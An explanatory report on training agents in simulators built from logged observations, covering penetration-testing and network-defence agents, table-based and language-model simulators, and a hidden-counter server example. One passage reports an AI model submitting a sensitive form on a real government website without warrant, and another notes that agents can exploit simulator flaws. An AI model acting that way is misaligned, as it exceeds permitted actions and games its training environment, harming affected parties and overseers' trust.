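# Simulators built from observations of a live system, and whether they can replace it

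## What is a simulator built from observation, and why train an agent in one?

A simulator is a program or model that computes how a system would respond to an action, without running the system's real software. Engineers usually write one by hand from what they know of the system, but a simulator can also be built from observations. An agent, meaning software that chooses actions towards some goal, works in the system for a time and logs its actions and the system's responses. The simulator is built from this log, and the agent trains in the simulator before it returns to the system. Control engineers have done something close to this for decades. They call it system identification, and it means fitting a mathematical model to measurements of a system's inputs and outputs. Researchers now apply the idea to computer networks, software services, robots and agents that run on language models.

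The live system is the environment in which the agent will finally act. Developers act in it, record the results, build a simulator from the records, train the agent there, and return to the live system to repeat the cycle. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes one version in seven steps, for agents that manage the security of computer networks. An engineer specifies the target system. The CSLE platform builds a replica of it, runs scenarios in the replica and collects logs. A statistical procedure turns the logs into a model, and the agent trains in the model before being tested in the replica. If it does well, the engineer deploys it in the target system; if not, the platform gathers more data and the agent trains again. The data and the test therefore both come from the replica, and the live system is involved only in the initial specification and the final deployment. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou,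 Liu and colleagues, 2024) likewise uses virtual machines in place of real hosts. This avoids running an untrained agent in a working network, but it means that "real" in this literature can refer to a careful copy.

### A server with a hidden counter

For example, an agent might manage a single server and see only whether it is up or down. The agent can query the server, which returns its status and changes nothing. It can also restart the server or update its software, and an update doesn't change whether the server is up or down. Inside the server, a counter tracks restarts since the last update, perhaps because each restart leaves behind a file that only an update clears. The server fails at every fourth restart since the last update and stays down until the next restart.

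Suppose the agent's job is to apply pending configuration changes, one per restart. It earns 1 point for a restart that leaves the server up, loses 5 for a restart that leaves it down, and loses 1 for an update. Queries don't change its score. The reward is the number of points gained or lost at each step. The state is everything that determines how the system will respond, here the status and the counter. An observation is the part of the state the agent sees, here "up" or "down". A transition is one step of interaction, made of an observation, an action and the next observation, such as (up, restart, up). A trace is a recorded sequence of actions and responses.

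The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The best long-run policy is to update after every third restart, which earns 3 − 1 = 2 points every four steps. Restarting without ever updating earns 3 − 5 = −2. The agent needs memory to time the update, because the current status is "up" both when the next restart will succeed and when it will fail.

A configuration snapshot records a system's set-up at one moment. It would list the server's services, software version and open ports, but not the counter. Two servers can therefore have identical snapshots even though only one of them will survive its next restart.

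### The same thing in notation

The standard mathematical form for a problem like this is the Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. R gives the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, however the system got there. The agent's aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total,

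J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. For the server, write a state as (status, n), with n the counter's position from 0 to 3. Then a restart leads from (up, n) to (up, n + 1) with probability 1 when n is 0, 1 or 2, and from (up, 3) to (down, 0) with probability 1. Nothing about this server is random.

The server only looks random from outside, and the partially observed form of the process captures this by adding a set of observations and a probability O(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. The policy can no longer take the state as its input, so it takes the history: aₜ = π(hₜ), with hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ). For the server, O(up | (up, n)) = 1 for every n, which means that the counter is hidden.

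An agent can use history to make up for much of what it cannot see. Suppose an agent knows the rule of four but has only a snapshot of a running server. It starts with a belief, which is a set of probabilities over states, that gives each counter position a probability of 1/4. The chance that its first restart fails is therefore 1/4. If that restart succeeds, the agent can rule out one position, and the chance that the next fails rises to 1/3. After a second success the chance is 1/2, and after a third it is 1. Each success makes the next restart more likely to fail, whereas a run of successes would normally suggest the opposite.

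*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses this form for recovery after a cyberattack. The hidden state has seven yes-or-no entries for each component of the network. One records whether the component is compromised, and the other six record which stages of recovery it has completed. The defender sees only logs and alerts, and its objective is to minimize the time its responses take rather than to maximize a reward.

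A simulator is a second decision process, M̂, that stands in for the live one, M. It offers the same actions and the same kinds of observation, but its probabilities and rewards are either estimated or handwritten. The sim-to-real gap is a policy's score J(π) in M̂ minus its score in M. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks*, consider the gap especially serious for reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and reward, because the agent acts on its errors and each action affects what it encounters next.

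### Emulators and simulators

There is often an emulator between the live system and the simulator. An emulator is a replica that runs real software on virtual machines or containers (packages that hold a program together with everything it needs to run). Hammar's replicas run the target's own software and configuration on virtualized hardware, with controlled network delays and artificial users to produce a workload. An emulator of the example server would include the hidden counter even if nobody knew about it, because it would run the same code and leave the same files behind. A simulator includes the counter only if somebody wrote it in or a fitting procedure recovered it from the data.

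The emulator is much slower than the simulator. An attack or a defensive change can take several minutes in one of Hammar's replicas, whereas the simulator models it as a single step of a decision process and finishes in milliseconds.

A simulator can run the same algorithm as a live system and still behave differently because it leaves out some of the software around the algorithm, which modellers are least likely to check. *Emulation vs Simulation* (Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for satellite networking. It compared congestion control algorithms, the rules a sender uses to decide how fast to send data, in a simulator and in an emulator that runs the Linux network software. One experiment ran an algorithm called BBRv3 over a link whose capacity, delay and loss rate changed at set times. The simulator originally lacked pacing (the even spacing of packets) and RACK (a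 way of detecting lost packets by elapsed time), and without pacing its sender could not behave as BBRv3 should. Adding pacing brought it closer to the emulator until packets began to be lost, and adding RACK removed much of the remaining difference. Small mismatches remained because of the timing of acknowledgements, the precision of timers and the rounding of numbers.

Emulators also have limitations. Valentine and colleagues could not run a whole satellite constellation in theirs, and two runs with identical settings gave different results because the host computer's timing varied, so they had to repeat runs and report averages. A simulator given the same random seed gives the same result every time, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of one change, but that result can still be wrong. Both tools also rely on assumptions about routing, because commercial satellite operators do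 not disclose how they route traffic.

The phrase "digital twin" is common in this field, but writers use it to mean different things. Hammar uses it for the emulator, and Gao and colleagues use it for a replica that supports both emulation and simulation. Li and colleagues, in their work on mobile networks, use it for a simulator that keeps receiving data from the live network and corrects itself.

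### Why not practise on the live system?

Agents are trained in simulators mostly because training takes so many attempts. Li and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions, and searching for good training settings multiplies that number. A million restarts of the example server would take almost two years at a minute each, but about 17 minutes in a simulator that takes a millisecond per restart. Many copies of the simulator can also run at once.

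Then there are the mistakes. An agent that learns by trial has to try things whose outcome it cannot predict, and some of them cannot be undone. A simulator can go back to its starting point after any disaster, and an engineer can set up rare situations in it that the live system might not produce for years. The agent with the server has to cause a failure in order to find out about the fourth restart, and it is better to do so where nobody is using the service. (This works only if the simulator contains the failure, which for a simulator built from records usually means that it has already happened to somebody.)

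Software that works on the open web has the same problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's model Claude, some of them on US government agency websites. In one case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. On a simulated site, the form would not have been sent to anyone. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact in the cases it had identified.

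Some of the speed is illusory, however, because in the kind of simulator that Valentine and colleagues used, the clock stops while the agent chooses its action. A large, slow policy is therefore not penalized for its slowness and always acts on a fresh observation. On a real network, it would first face a delay between observing and acting after deployment.

### The case for a learned go-between

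Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues for putting a learned model between agents and any environment where actions take a lot of time or other resources. Reinforcement learning has done best where attempts take very little of either, as in board games, competition mathematics and programming puzzles. In machine-learning engineering, a single action may be a training run of hours or days, and checking a scientific result can take months. Yang concludes that agents in such fields are limited by the time and resources each action takes.

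Delay also harms the learning itself. Training may change the policy many times before the reward for an action arrives. Common algorithms correct for this by weighting each old action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. After many updates, this ratio can grow or shrink exponentially, so that a few old actions dominate the next update or none has much effect.

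Yang's solution is a world model that learns how the environment changes, what reward follows, and which tasks come up. The agent trains mostly in the model and occasionally acts in the real environment to gather data and check its progress. The data improve both the model and the agent. Yang extends the argument to purely digital work, where an action may take no time but an agent practising in a live user account could move real money or expose private information.

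This is a position paper with one modest new measurement, which is that the training loss of video-prediction models fell as they grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. That is evidence that larger models predict better, but little evidence that an agent trained inside one will do better outside. Yang concedes that agents can exploit a simulator's flaws, and that a simulated website only approximates what happens behind the page, such as the processing of a payment. Yang rejects the suggestion that agents should simply practise more in the real environment, because this costs too much and is unsafe where the stakes are high. That argument is persuasive for robots and laboratories, but weak for a spare server that restarts in seconds. If an operator has the software and can copy it, an emulator also includes the hidden processes, so nobody has to discover them.

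The argument for training an agent in a simulator built from observation is strongest when nobody can copy the live system. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) presents *Trace2Env*, a system for cases where the original may be inaccessible or impractical to reproduce, so recorded traces have to supply the environment instead.

Zhou and colleagues, who work on automated penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system in order to find its weaknesses), have their agent save the host configurations it observes in a structured text file, which then serves as the simulator. They write that because the file comes from actual feedback, training against it theoretically "equates to interacting with a real environment". In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) also generate a simulator from recorded transitions.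 They acknowledge that they use the agent's observation in place of the network's true state, which is unknown. In the example server, the same substitution would merge the four counter positions of a running server into one condition, "up". If the record covers an update and the three successful restarts after it, every entry is correct, but a simulator that reproduces those entries will restart successfully forever. Does building a simulator from real feedback make it equivalent to the real system, and if not, what else would have to be true for it to be equivalent?

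## How does an agent turn observed configurations and logs into a simulator?

An agent can record a system's configuration or the outcome of each action it takes. Zhou and colleagues built simulators from recorded configurations, and Li and colleagues built theirs from logs of actions and outcomes. In both cases, the designer has to supply the parts of the simulator that the records leave out.

### Saving a snapshot

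Zhou and colleagues' system, GAP, trains an agent on a virtual machine with one known vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider take control. The agent starts with no knowledge of the machine. It scans the machine, tries actions, learns from the rewards, and saves the scan results in JSON, a text format that stores values under named fields. The published example has fields for the machine's address, operating system, open ports (numbered channels on which programs accept connections), services, and website fingerprint (details that reveal the website's software). When the agent scans the simulated machine, it gets the saved text back immediately.

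That is enough to simulate a scan, which only reports how the machine is set up. But a list of settings doesn't determine whether an attempt to take control would work, so the designer has to add a rule, for example that the attempt matching the machine's vulnerability always succeeds and every other attempt fails. In this study such a rule would be close to the truth, because Zhou and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that they could exploit reliably. The rule would be wrong for a machine where the right action works half the time, or works once and then crashes the service, and the snapshot wouldn't show this.

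The designer also supplies the list of actions (100, 500 or 1,000, depending on the experiment) and the rewards. The agent earns 1,000 points for taking control of the machine and 100 for gathering useful information about it, and loses 10 for a wrong or illogical action. Experts estimated these rewards. Zhou and colleagues note that there is no objective standard for the best strategy in this kind of work, so nobody can check the rewards against one.

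A snapshot of the example server would likewise answer a query correctly, but someone would have to specify what a restart does. A designer who had never seen the server fail would probably write that the server is up after a restart.

### Writing varied copies

An agent trained on one machine tends to learn that machine's incidental details. One of the training machines ran its web application on port 8080. When Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for a machine that might have the same vulnerability, they found one with different ports open and different web server software. If the agent associates port 8080 with the right action, it may fail on the second machine even though the same action would work there.

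The usual remedy in robotics is domain randomization, which means training a policy across many varied copies of a simulator so that it does not depend on the details of one. With enough variety, the real system should look to the agent like one more variation. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey, calls it the most common way to carry a policy from simulation to reality. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides it into visual randomization, which varies a scene's lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction.

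A program can vary lighting at random, but a random change to a scan result may describe a machine that could not exist. Zhou and colleagues therefore had a language model, GLM-4, write the copies. They gave it the public description of the vulnerability and the saved snapshot, and asked for five different scan results with an explanation of why each was plausible. In their published example, the model moved the web application from port 8080 to port 9000 and changed the versions of the operating system, the web server and the application. The new application version is still in the range that the public description lists as vulnerable, which is necessary because the agent would otherwise learn to attack a flaw that the machine doesn't have.

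No machine ever ran with these settings, so this part of the simulator rests on the language model's general knowledge of computers rather than on observation. The model can make mistakes. In the journal version of the study, Zhou and colleagues say that experts reviewed the copies and removed those with obvious errors or contradictions, but subtle errors could remain.

The copies differ mainly in what a scan returns, and every copy of a machine has the same vulnerability, so GAP's method is closer to visual randomization than to dynamics randomization. It can teach an agent to ignore a port number, but it cannot introduce behaviour that neither the snapshot nor the language model includes. A hundred snapshots of the example server with different ports and software versions would all lack the counter. To randomize the dynamics, a designer would have to write copies that fail at the third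 restart, the fifth, or at random, and would first have to suspect that restarts could cause a failure.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains such agents on examples with noisy text in place of sensor noise, temporary tool errors in place of changes in physics, and irrelevant extra tools in place of visual clutter. It goes further than GAP because the temporary errors change how the environment behaves as well as how it looks.

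### Training across the copies

GAP combines the varied copies with meta-learning, which trains a policy to be a good starting point for further learning. Suppose there are n copies, and let Jᵢ(φ) be the expected total reward in copy i of a policy whose neural network has weights φ. Ordinary training across the copies would look for the weights with the highest average reward. The method in GAP, called MAML, looks for weights that do well after a small adjustment to each copy. The agent first plays some episodes (complete attempts at the task) in each copy and takes a trial step towards better weights for that copy:

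φᵢ = φ + α ∇Jᵢ(φ).

Here ∇Jᵢ(φ) is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and α sets the length of the step. The agent then plays more episodes with each set of adjusted weights and uses the results to move the starting weights:

φ ← φ + β ∇ Σᵢ Jᵢ(φᵢ).

The second formula scores a starting point by how well it performs after one training step, and β again sets the step size. The simulator reads its responses from a file, so it is practical for the agent to run all these extra episodes.

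### The test on altered machines

Zhou and colleagues used 20 virtual machines, each with a different vulnerability. They made three altered versions of each machine by hand, changing features such as ports, services, operating system versions and website fingerprints but keeping the vulnerability. They ran the trained agents on the altered machines without further training. The two baselines, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and APRIL (an earlier system from the same team), trained only on the original machine. The table gives the average results of three training runs. The last column is the average score on the original machines minus the average on the altered ones.

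| Training | Success rate on altered machines | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| APRIL, original machine only | 0.14 | 990 |
| PPO, original machine only | 0.44 | 624 |
| GAP, three copies | 0.83 | 172 |
| GAP, five copies | 0.92 | 52 |
| GAP, eight copies | 0.91 | 61 |

All the agents did well on the machines they had trained on, so the baselines' low scores come from the changes in settings. APRIL's drop is nearly as large as the whole reward for taking control of a machine. Three copies removed most of the problem. The difference between five copies and eight is less than one machine in 60, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent had stopped learning from further variety.

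The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the copies from that of meta-learning, because no agent trained on varied copies with an ordinary algorithm. The copies probably account for most of the effect, because meta-learning prepares an agent to adapt and the agents had no chance to adapt in this test. The test was also favourable, since the researchers altered the same kinds of settings that the language model had varied.

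In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues moved each agent to a machine with a different vulnerability and this time let it continue training there. GAP's agent began with an average score of 589, against 367 for APRIL, 130 for PPO and 47 for an agent with no earlier training. It trained on the new machine for 2,429 seconds on average, 40% less than the 4,045 seconds for the agent with no earlier training. For single machines like these, the simulator helps mainly by providing many different machines to practise on. Speed matters less, because even the longer training time is little more than an hour.

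The study does not show how closely the copy matches the original. That would require scoring the same policy on both the simulated machine and the virtual machine that the snapshot describes. Zhou and colleagues don't report this comparison, and the drop in the table is between one set of virtual machines and another. GAP's agents still succeeded on the original machines after training in the copies, so that training did not ruin their performance, but they had also trained on the originals beforehand. The journal version, published in December 2025, reports the same success rates and makes a stronger claim that the simulator is equivalent to the original, but it doesn't include the comparison either.

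### Counting logged outcomes

CyGIL, the system that Li and colleagues built, records what actions do, so nobody has to write a rule for each one. An agent acts in an emulated network while the system logs every transition, and the simulator is a table made from this log. If the log contains the action a at the observation o a total of N(o, a) times, and the observation o′ followed on N(o, a, o′) of those occasions, then the table gives o′ the probability

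P̂(o′ | o, a) = N(o, a, o′) / N(o, a).

To simulate a step, the program looks up the current observation and the chosen action, draws one of the recorded outcomes according to these probabilities, and returns it. An action that worked 6 times out of 10 in the log will work 60% of the time in the simulator.

The program that makes the table treats actions and observations just as labels to count, so Li and colleagues can use it unchanged for another network, whereas a handwritten simulator needs new code for each new kind of action. The agent also chooses among the same detailed actions in the simulator and in the emulator. In many handwritten security simulators, a single abstract action stands for ten or more real ones, so a policy trained there can't act directly on a real network.

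The designer still decides what goes into an observation, which actions the agent may take, how to score them and when an episode ends. The scoring is separate from the table, so one log can serve several tasks if it contains the transitions that matter for each.

In the main experiment, the agent plays an attacker who already controls one computer in a network of nine and tries to gain control of the central server. It has 16 types of action. Reaching the goal earns 100 points. With each action, the agent loses 1 point for every computer it controls, or 8 if it lacks information the action requires. The best possible score is 92. Training in the emulator took between 7 and 20 days, depending on the learning algorithm, because every action ran for real and the network had to be reset after each episode. In the simulator, three algorithms reached the best policy in about 6, 17 and 26 minutes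 on average.

### The server as a table

Suppose an agent has logged 20 restarts of the example server, all while the server was up. Seventeen left it up and three took it down. The table therefore assigns a probability of 17/20 = 0.85 that restarting a running server will leave it up. This probability is the same for every such restart, because the observation is always "up".

According to the table, the chance of surviving four restarts in a row without an update is 0.85⁴, or 52%. On the real server the chance is zero, because one of any four restarts in a row must fail. The table gives a 0.85³, or 61%, chance of surviving three restarts straight after an update, but on the real server those three always succeed. So the table overestimates the risky plan's chance of success and underestimates the safe plan's, even though every entry in the log is true.

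An agent trained in this table would learn never to update the server, because in the table an update loses a point and has no effect on anything that follows. Restarting a running server earns 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 points on average, and restarting a server that is down always succeeds and earns 1. If the agent only restarts, the simulated server is up before 87% of restarts, so the agent averages about 0.22 points per restart. On the real server, the same policy loses half a point per restart.

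A longer log of the same kind would not help, because this server has no fixed probability to estimate. The table's figure of 0.85 depends on how often the agent that made the log happened to update. The figure would have been 1 if the agent had updated after every third restart, and about two-thirds in the long run if it had never updated. If the restarts were independent, 20 of them would place the true probability only between about 0.62 and 0.97, and more entries would narrow that range.

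A better choice of observation does help. Suppose that the 20 restarts came in six rounds, each beginning with an update to a running server. In three rounds the agent restarted the server until it failed. In two it stopped after three restarts, and in one it stopped after two. Sorting the same 20 entries by the number of earlier restarts in the round gives this:

| Restarts since the update | Logged restarts | Successes |
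|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The table now shows the rule of four, and an agent could learn from it when to update. But a person, not the counting procedure, had to think of including the number of restarts in the observation. A designer who doesn't know what matters could include the last several observations and actions, but each added step multiplies the number of rows and leaves fewer entries in each.

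CyGIL's observations contain more than "up" and "down". Each one includes what the attacking agent's actions have revealed so far, so it partly summarizes the agent's past. That is probably one reason why observations worked in place of the unknown state in this experiment. They would work less well where the network changes in ways that the agent's actions don't reveal.

### When the log has no entry

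The table has nothing to return when the agent tries an action that the log never records at the current observation. Li and colleagues fill these gaps with a default response, the outcome they consider most likely. For an attacking agent, this is usually the same observation again, because most actions are impossible in most situations and change nothing. They point out that this default doesn't suit a defending agent, whose actions normally have effects.

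The default is a guess by the designer, and its effect on training depends on the scoring. CyGIL usually treats an unrecorded action as one for which the agent lacks the necessary information, so the action achieves nothing and the agent loses 8 points per computer. The agent learns to stay with actions that the log covers. This keeps it from inventing successes, but also from discovering a better route that nobody has logged. On the example server, "nothing changes" would be the right default for a query but the wrong one for restarting a server that is down. If the log lacked that transition, the agent would conclude that a failed server can never recover.

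A simulator built from logs can also make rare failures too common. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator made from about 157,000 logged steps. Some virtual machines crashed or needed resetting during the logging, and these events were kept in the data for realism. Agents that had learned the best policy then sometimes got erratic scores in the simulator, because they met these failures more often there than in the network itself. This can happen when the logs contain few examples of an action. If an action appears three times at some observation and a machine crashed on one of those occasions, the simulated machine will crash on a third of all later attempts. The agents still learned the right policy and carried it out in more than 50 test episodes in the emulator, so the simulator was more useful for training them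 than for measuring their performance. Li and colleagues advise testing in the emulator as well.

### Alternating between the emulator and the simulator

The table is useful only if the log covers the situations the policy will encounter and the actions it will take. Li and colleagues call a simulator sufficient if an agent can learn the best policy in it. Ten days of random actions in the emulator did not produce a sufficient simulator. The best plan in this network needs at least six different actions in the right order, and an agent picking randomly from 16 has one chance in about 17 million of choosing those six in a row. Episodes of 80 or more steps improve those odds, but a random agent still seldom reaches the later stages of the plan, so the log contains little about them.

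Logs from a complete training session in the emulator did produce a sufficient simulator, because a learning agent spends more and more of its time near the goal. But by then the agent has already learned the policy in the emulator, so the simulator saves time only when the researchers later want to try another algorithm or scoring rule.

Li and colleagues got around this by alternating between the emulator and a simulator. They first trained an agent in the emulator for 35.5 hours (113 episodes and a little over 8,000 steps, or roughly 16 seconds a step). They stopped when its average score had risen from −912 to −0.9, still far below 92. Making a simulator from the log took a few seconds. A new agent trained there for 29 minutes and raised the average to 26.5, but it did badly when tested, even in the simulator, because it kept encountering actions with no entry in the log.

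The researchers then moved this agent into the emulator, where it continued to train and add to the log. It now explored much better than an untrained agent and reached parts of the network that mattered. After every four episodes, the researchers built a new simulator from the enlarged log and trained a fresh agent in it. After eight episodes, which took about an hour, the log was good enough that an agent trained for four minutes in the newest simulator learned the best policy. In the emulator, that agent followed the best plan in all 50 test runs.

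The whole process took about 37 hours. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) later cut this to about 15 hours by using a learning algorithm that needs fewer steps in the emulator. They put the time for training only in the emulator at more than 96 hours.

By the end, the agent in the emulator was still far from the best policy, although its log contained everything another agent needed to learn that policy. This is possible because a table can join transitions from different episodes. If one episode went from A to B and another from B to C, an agent in the simulator can go from A to C, even if no agent has ever done so in the emulator. The agent in the emulator would need many slow attempts to combine the same transitions.

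Joining transitions this way is sound only if B is the same situation in both episodes. On the example server it isn't, because "up" hides four counter positions. Joining transitions is why the table needs so little data, but it also produces false sequences when the observation leaves something out.

The 50 successful runs are good evidence that this did not happen on the route the policy followed. They provide little evidence about the rest of the table, since a policy that follows one plan visits only a small part of it. The runs also cover only one task on one small network. The "real" network to which Li and colleagues describe transferring the policy was the emulator, running on virtual machines on a laptop, and the log came from that emulator too. The researchers describe their rules for when to switch between emulator and simulator as heuristics that need more study.

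### When the network changes

A table describes the network as it was when the agent made the log. Li and colleagues found that their trained agents coped with new network addresses, which the observation left out, but failed after other changes irrelevant to the task, such as discovering the computers in a different order or finding more services on one of them. These changes caused failures because they altered the observation, even though the same plan would often still have worked.

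Zhou and colleagues deal with this problem by varying the irrelevant details, whereas Li and colleagues removed them. They reduced the observation to whether the agent has obtained each type of information it needs for its actions, and whether the last action produced anything new. As a result, the agent can no longer single out a particular computer to act on. Training in the simulator took about 70% longer but still less than an hour. They then tested the agent in four altered versions of the emulated network. They changed the addresses in the first, changed the names and the order of discovery in the second, added and removed computers in the third, and moved important computers to other parts of the network in the fourth. The agent completed the best plan in all ten runs in each version. The vulnerabilities and the necessary connections stayed in place throughout, so the plan never had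 to change.

Removing a detail is safe only if it is irrelevant. If someone removed the number of restarts since the last update from the example server's observations because it looked irrelevant, the agent's table would again give 0.85 every time.

After these two studies, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) moved defending agents from a simulator to a target network. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) moved policies between existing simulators, on the grounds that a faithful replica of every network would cost too much. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses no logs from the target environment and has a language model write the environment's responses from descriptions of the tools, the required response formats and an example of a completed task.

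## How can a language model build or act as the simulator?

A language model can write a new response where CyGIL's table falls back on a default one. Because it was trained on the manuals and printed output of many systems, it can give a plausible answer to a command that appears in no trace, but the answer can be wrong and look just as plausible.

Developers use this ability in three ways. The simplest is direct prediction. The model receives a description d of the environment, the history hₜ and the agent's action aₜ, and writes the next observation:

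ôₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | d, hₜ, aₜ).

A model used like this is called a language world model. It needs almost no preparation, but every simulated step takes a model call. The only state is the text of the history, which makes consistency difficult. For example, deleting a file usually prints nothing, so the model has to infer from the delete command alone that an attempt to read the file many turns later should fail. Engineers also can't inspect the reasons for a response.

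Another way is to give the model a structured record of the environment to consult before it answers, and a place to write down what has changed. An engineer can inspect both. The simulator should stay consistent longer, but each step takes several model calls.

The model can also write a program that simulates the system, or rebuild the original system's files so that real software can run on them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the model then "builds" a simulation instead of simulating the world itself. Once the program exists, each step takes almost no compute, and an engineer can read the code and correct a single line. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that where the environment has precise rules, execution is easier to reproduce than free-form prediction. But the program can't handle cases outside its code, for which a language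 model could still improvise a response.

For the example server, a direct predictor would probably predict "up" after every restart unless the history contained enough failures to show the pattern. A structured record could include a field that counts restarts since the last update, and a program could include a line that takes the server down at the fourth restart. An engineer could check either one for the counter.

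### Direct prediction and the replay test

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and found it unreliable as a simulator. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models in five text environments, including ALFWorld (household tasks carried out by typed commands), SciWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (an online store). A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's real response exactly. In ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time with no examples and 77% with three. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 99.9% in ALFWorld after training on 40,000 recorded episodes, and 79% in WebShop after training on 70,000.

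So recorded interactions helped far more than a stronger model did. However, the ALFWorld and SciWorld figures overstate how well the simulator would work for a developer who has only an agent's traces. In those two environments, the simulator started with a full description of the environment, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

One correct response doesn't show that a simulator can sustain a whole task, so the study also used a replay test. An agent attempts each task once in the real environment and once in the simulator. The researchers then run the actions from the simulated attempt in the real environment, in the same order, and see whether they complete the task. They summarize the result as a consistency ratio:

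consistency ratio = success rate on replay / success rate when acting in the real environment.

With the trained Qwen model as the simulator, the average ratio over seven agents was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The lower ratio in WebShop was mostly due to the simulated search results. A model can learn how online stores behave in general without learning which products a particular store sells. Starting the simulation from real search results raised the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, from 0.56 to nearly 1.

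The ratio does not show how many tasks an agent solved. GPT-4o-mini has a ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld, but it solved fewer than 8% of the tasks in either setting. The ratio also compares only totals, so an agent would score 1 if its live attempts solved one half of the tasks and its replayed attempts solved the other half. The ratio can exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 in SciWorld, where it was 1.07.

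### How Trace2Env turns traces into a record

Trace2Env, the system from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, turns traces into a structured record called a worldbook, without training a model. A language-model agent consults the worldbook to act as the environment. This simulating agent is separate from the task agent, which tries to complete a task in that environment.

A language model builds the worldbook in advance. It first gathers evidence by pairing each recorded action with its result, then extracting the facts that the result reveals, the changes the action seems to have caused and how uncertain they are. Trace2Env leaves out a change if it is unclear which action caused it. The evidence also includes the original response, which ordinary code keeps word for word so that details the model overlooked are still available later.

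The model uses the evidence to write schemas, which list the possible actions and the variables that make up the state. For a Linux terminal, the variables include the files, the installed programs, the current directory and whether a running program has control of the screen. Later changes to the state can use only the listed variables.

The model then proposes rules about what actions do and reviews them against cases that support or contradict them. If the same action succeeded in one trace and failed in another, the rule may lack a condition. A counterexample can narrow a rule or leave it marked as tentative. Only well-supported rules become executable. In the terminal worldbook, which was made from 20 traces with 334 turns, three of 12 candidate rules did. The worldbook also contains looser notes and descriptions of how responses usually look. Each rule links to the episodes and turns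 that support it, so an engineer who doubts the rule can check them.

On the example server, this review is the step that might find the counter. Apart from the outcome, a restart that worked and one that failed would look identical in the record. That suggests a missing condition, and the model might guess that the number of earlier restarts matters. But it might not, and if the schemas had no variable for that number, the simulator could not store the count.

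### Keeping general knowledge apart from the current episode

Traces show how an environment behaves, but they also contain facts specific to the recorded episode. A recorded command that printed the contents of report.txt shows how the terminal displays a file, but not that report.txt exists in the next episode. Trace2Env therefore keeps three things separate: the worldbook, which never changes during simulation; the state of the current episode; and a memory of the episode's actions and responses. If the state has no entry for a file, the simulating agent treats the file as unknown, not as absent.

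When the agent looks up an old turn, a fixed procedure labels it as supporting evidence, as uncertain, or as useful only for the format of the response. In one terminal episode, the task agent installed the Python package pandas, and the real terminal also installed two packages that pandas depends on. Direct prediction listed only pandas and gave the wrong version. Trace2Env had a list of the packages already installed in this episode, taken from an earlier screen, and a turn from a different task where installing pandas had also installed the same two packages. Trace2Env predicted all three packages with the right versions.

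For each action, the simulating agent proposes a response and a list of changes to the state. A separate program, the harness, applies the changes to a copy of the state and checks them. Each variable in the list must exist, be allowed to change and be given a value of the right type. Any rule the agent relied on must produce the proposed change, and the new state must not break any recorded constraint. If the proposal passes, the harness saves the new state for the next turn.

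These checks can catch an impossible change, but not a false one that is well formed. The harness also accepts changes that no rule covers, because otherwise the simulator couldn't handle anything new. When a proposal failed the checks in the reported experiments, the harness discarded the changes but still returned the response, so a task agent could read that something had happened when the saved state had not changed. Trace2Env has a stricter setting that stops instead, but the experiments didn't use it.

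### What the record added to the predictions

The researchers first tested single responses in seven environments, including terminals, Android phones and websites. Another language model scored each prediction out of 100, using the method from the AgentWorldBench benchmark. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, Trace2Env averaged 75.9, compared with 69.5 for direct prediction.

Much of that gain doesn't need the full system. Adding the five most similar recorded turns to the prompt raised the average to 73.8, and pasting in material from the worldbook raised it to 74.4. The harness with no worldbook reached only 70.8, so the records mattered more than the harness, at least for predicting one response at a time.

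The researchers also tested the parts of the worldbook separately in the terminal environment. With only the schemas, the score was 62.1. Adding rules and notes didn't help (60.7), while adding evidence, in the form of recorded turns, raised it to 64.2. Adding both raised it to 64.9. The rules and notes therefore helped only alongside the recorded turns, and that gain of 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.6, could easily be chance. The model seems to have benefited more from the terminal's recorded output than from a summary of how terminals behave.

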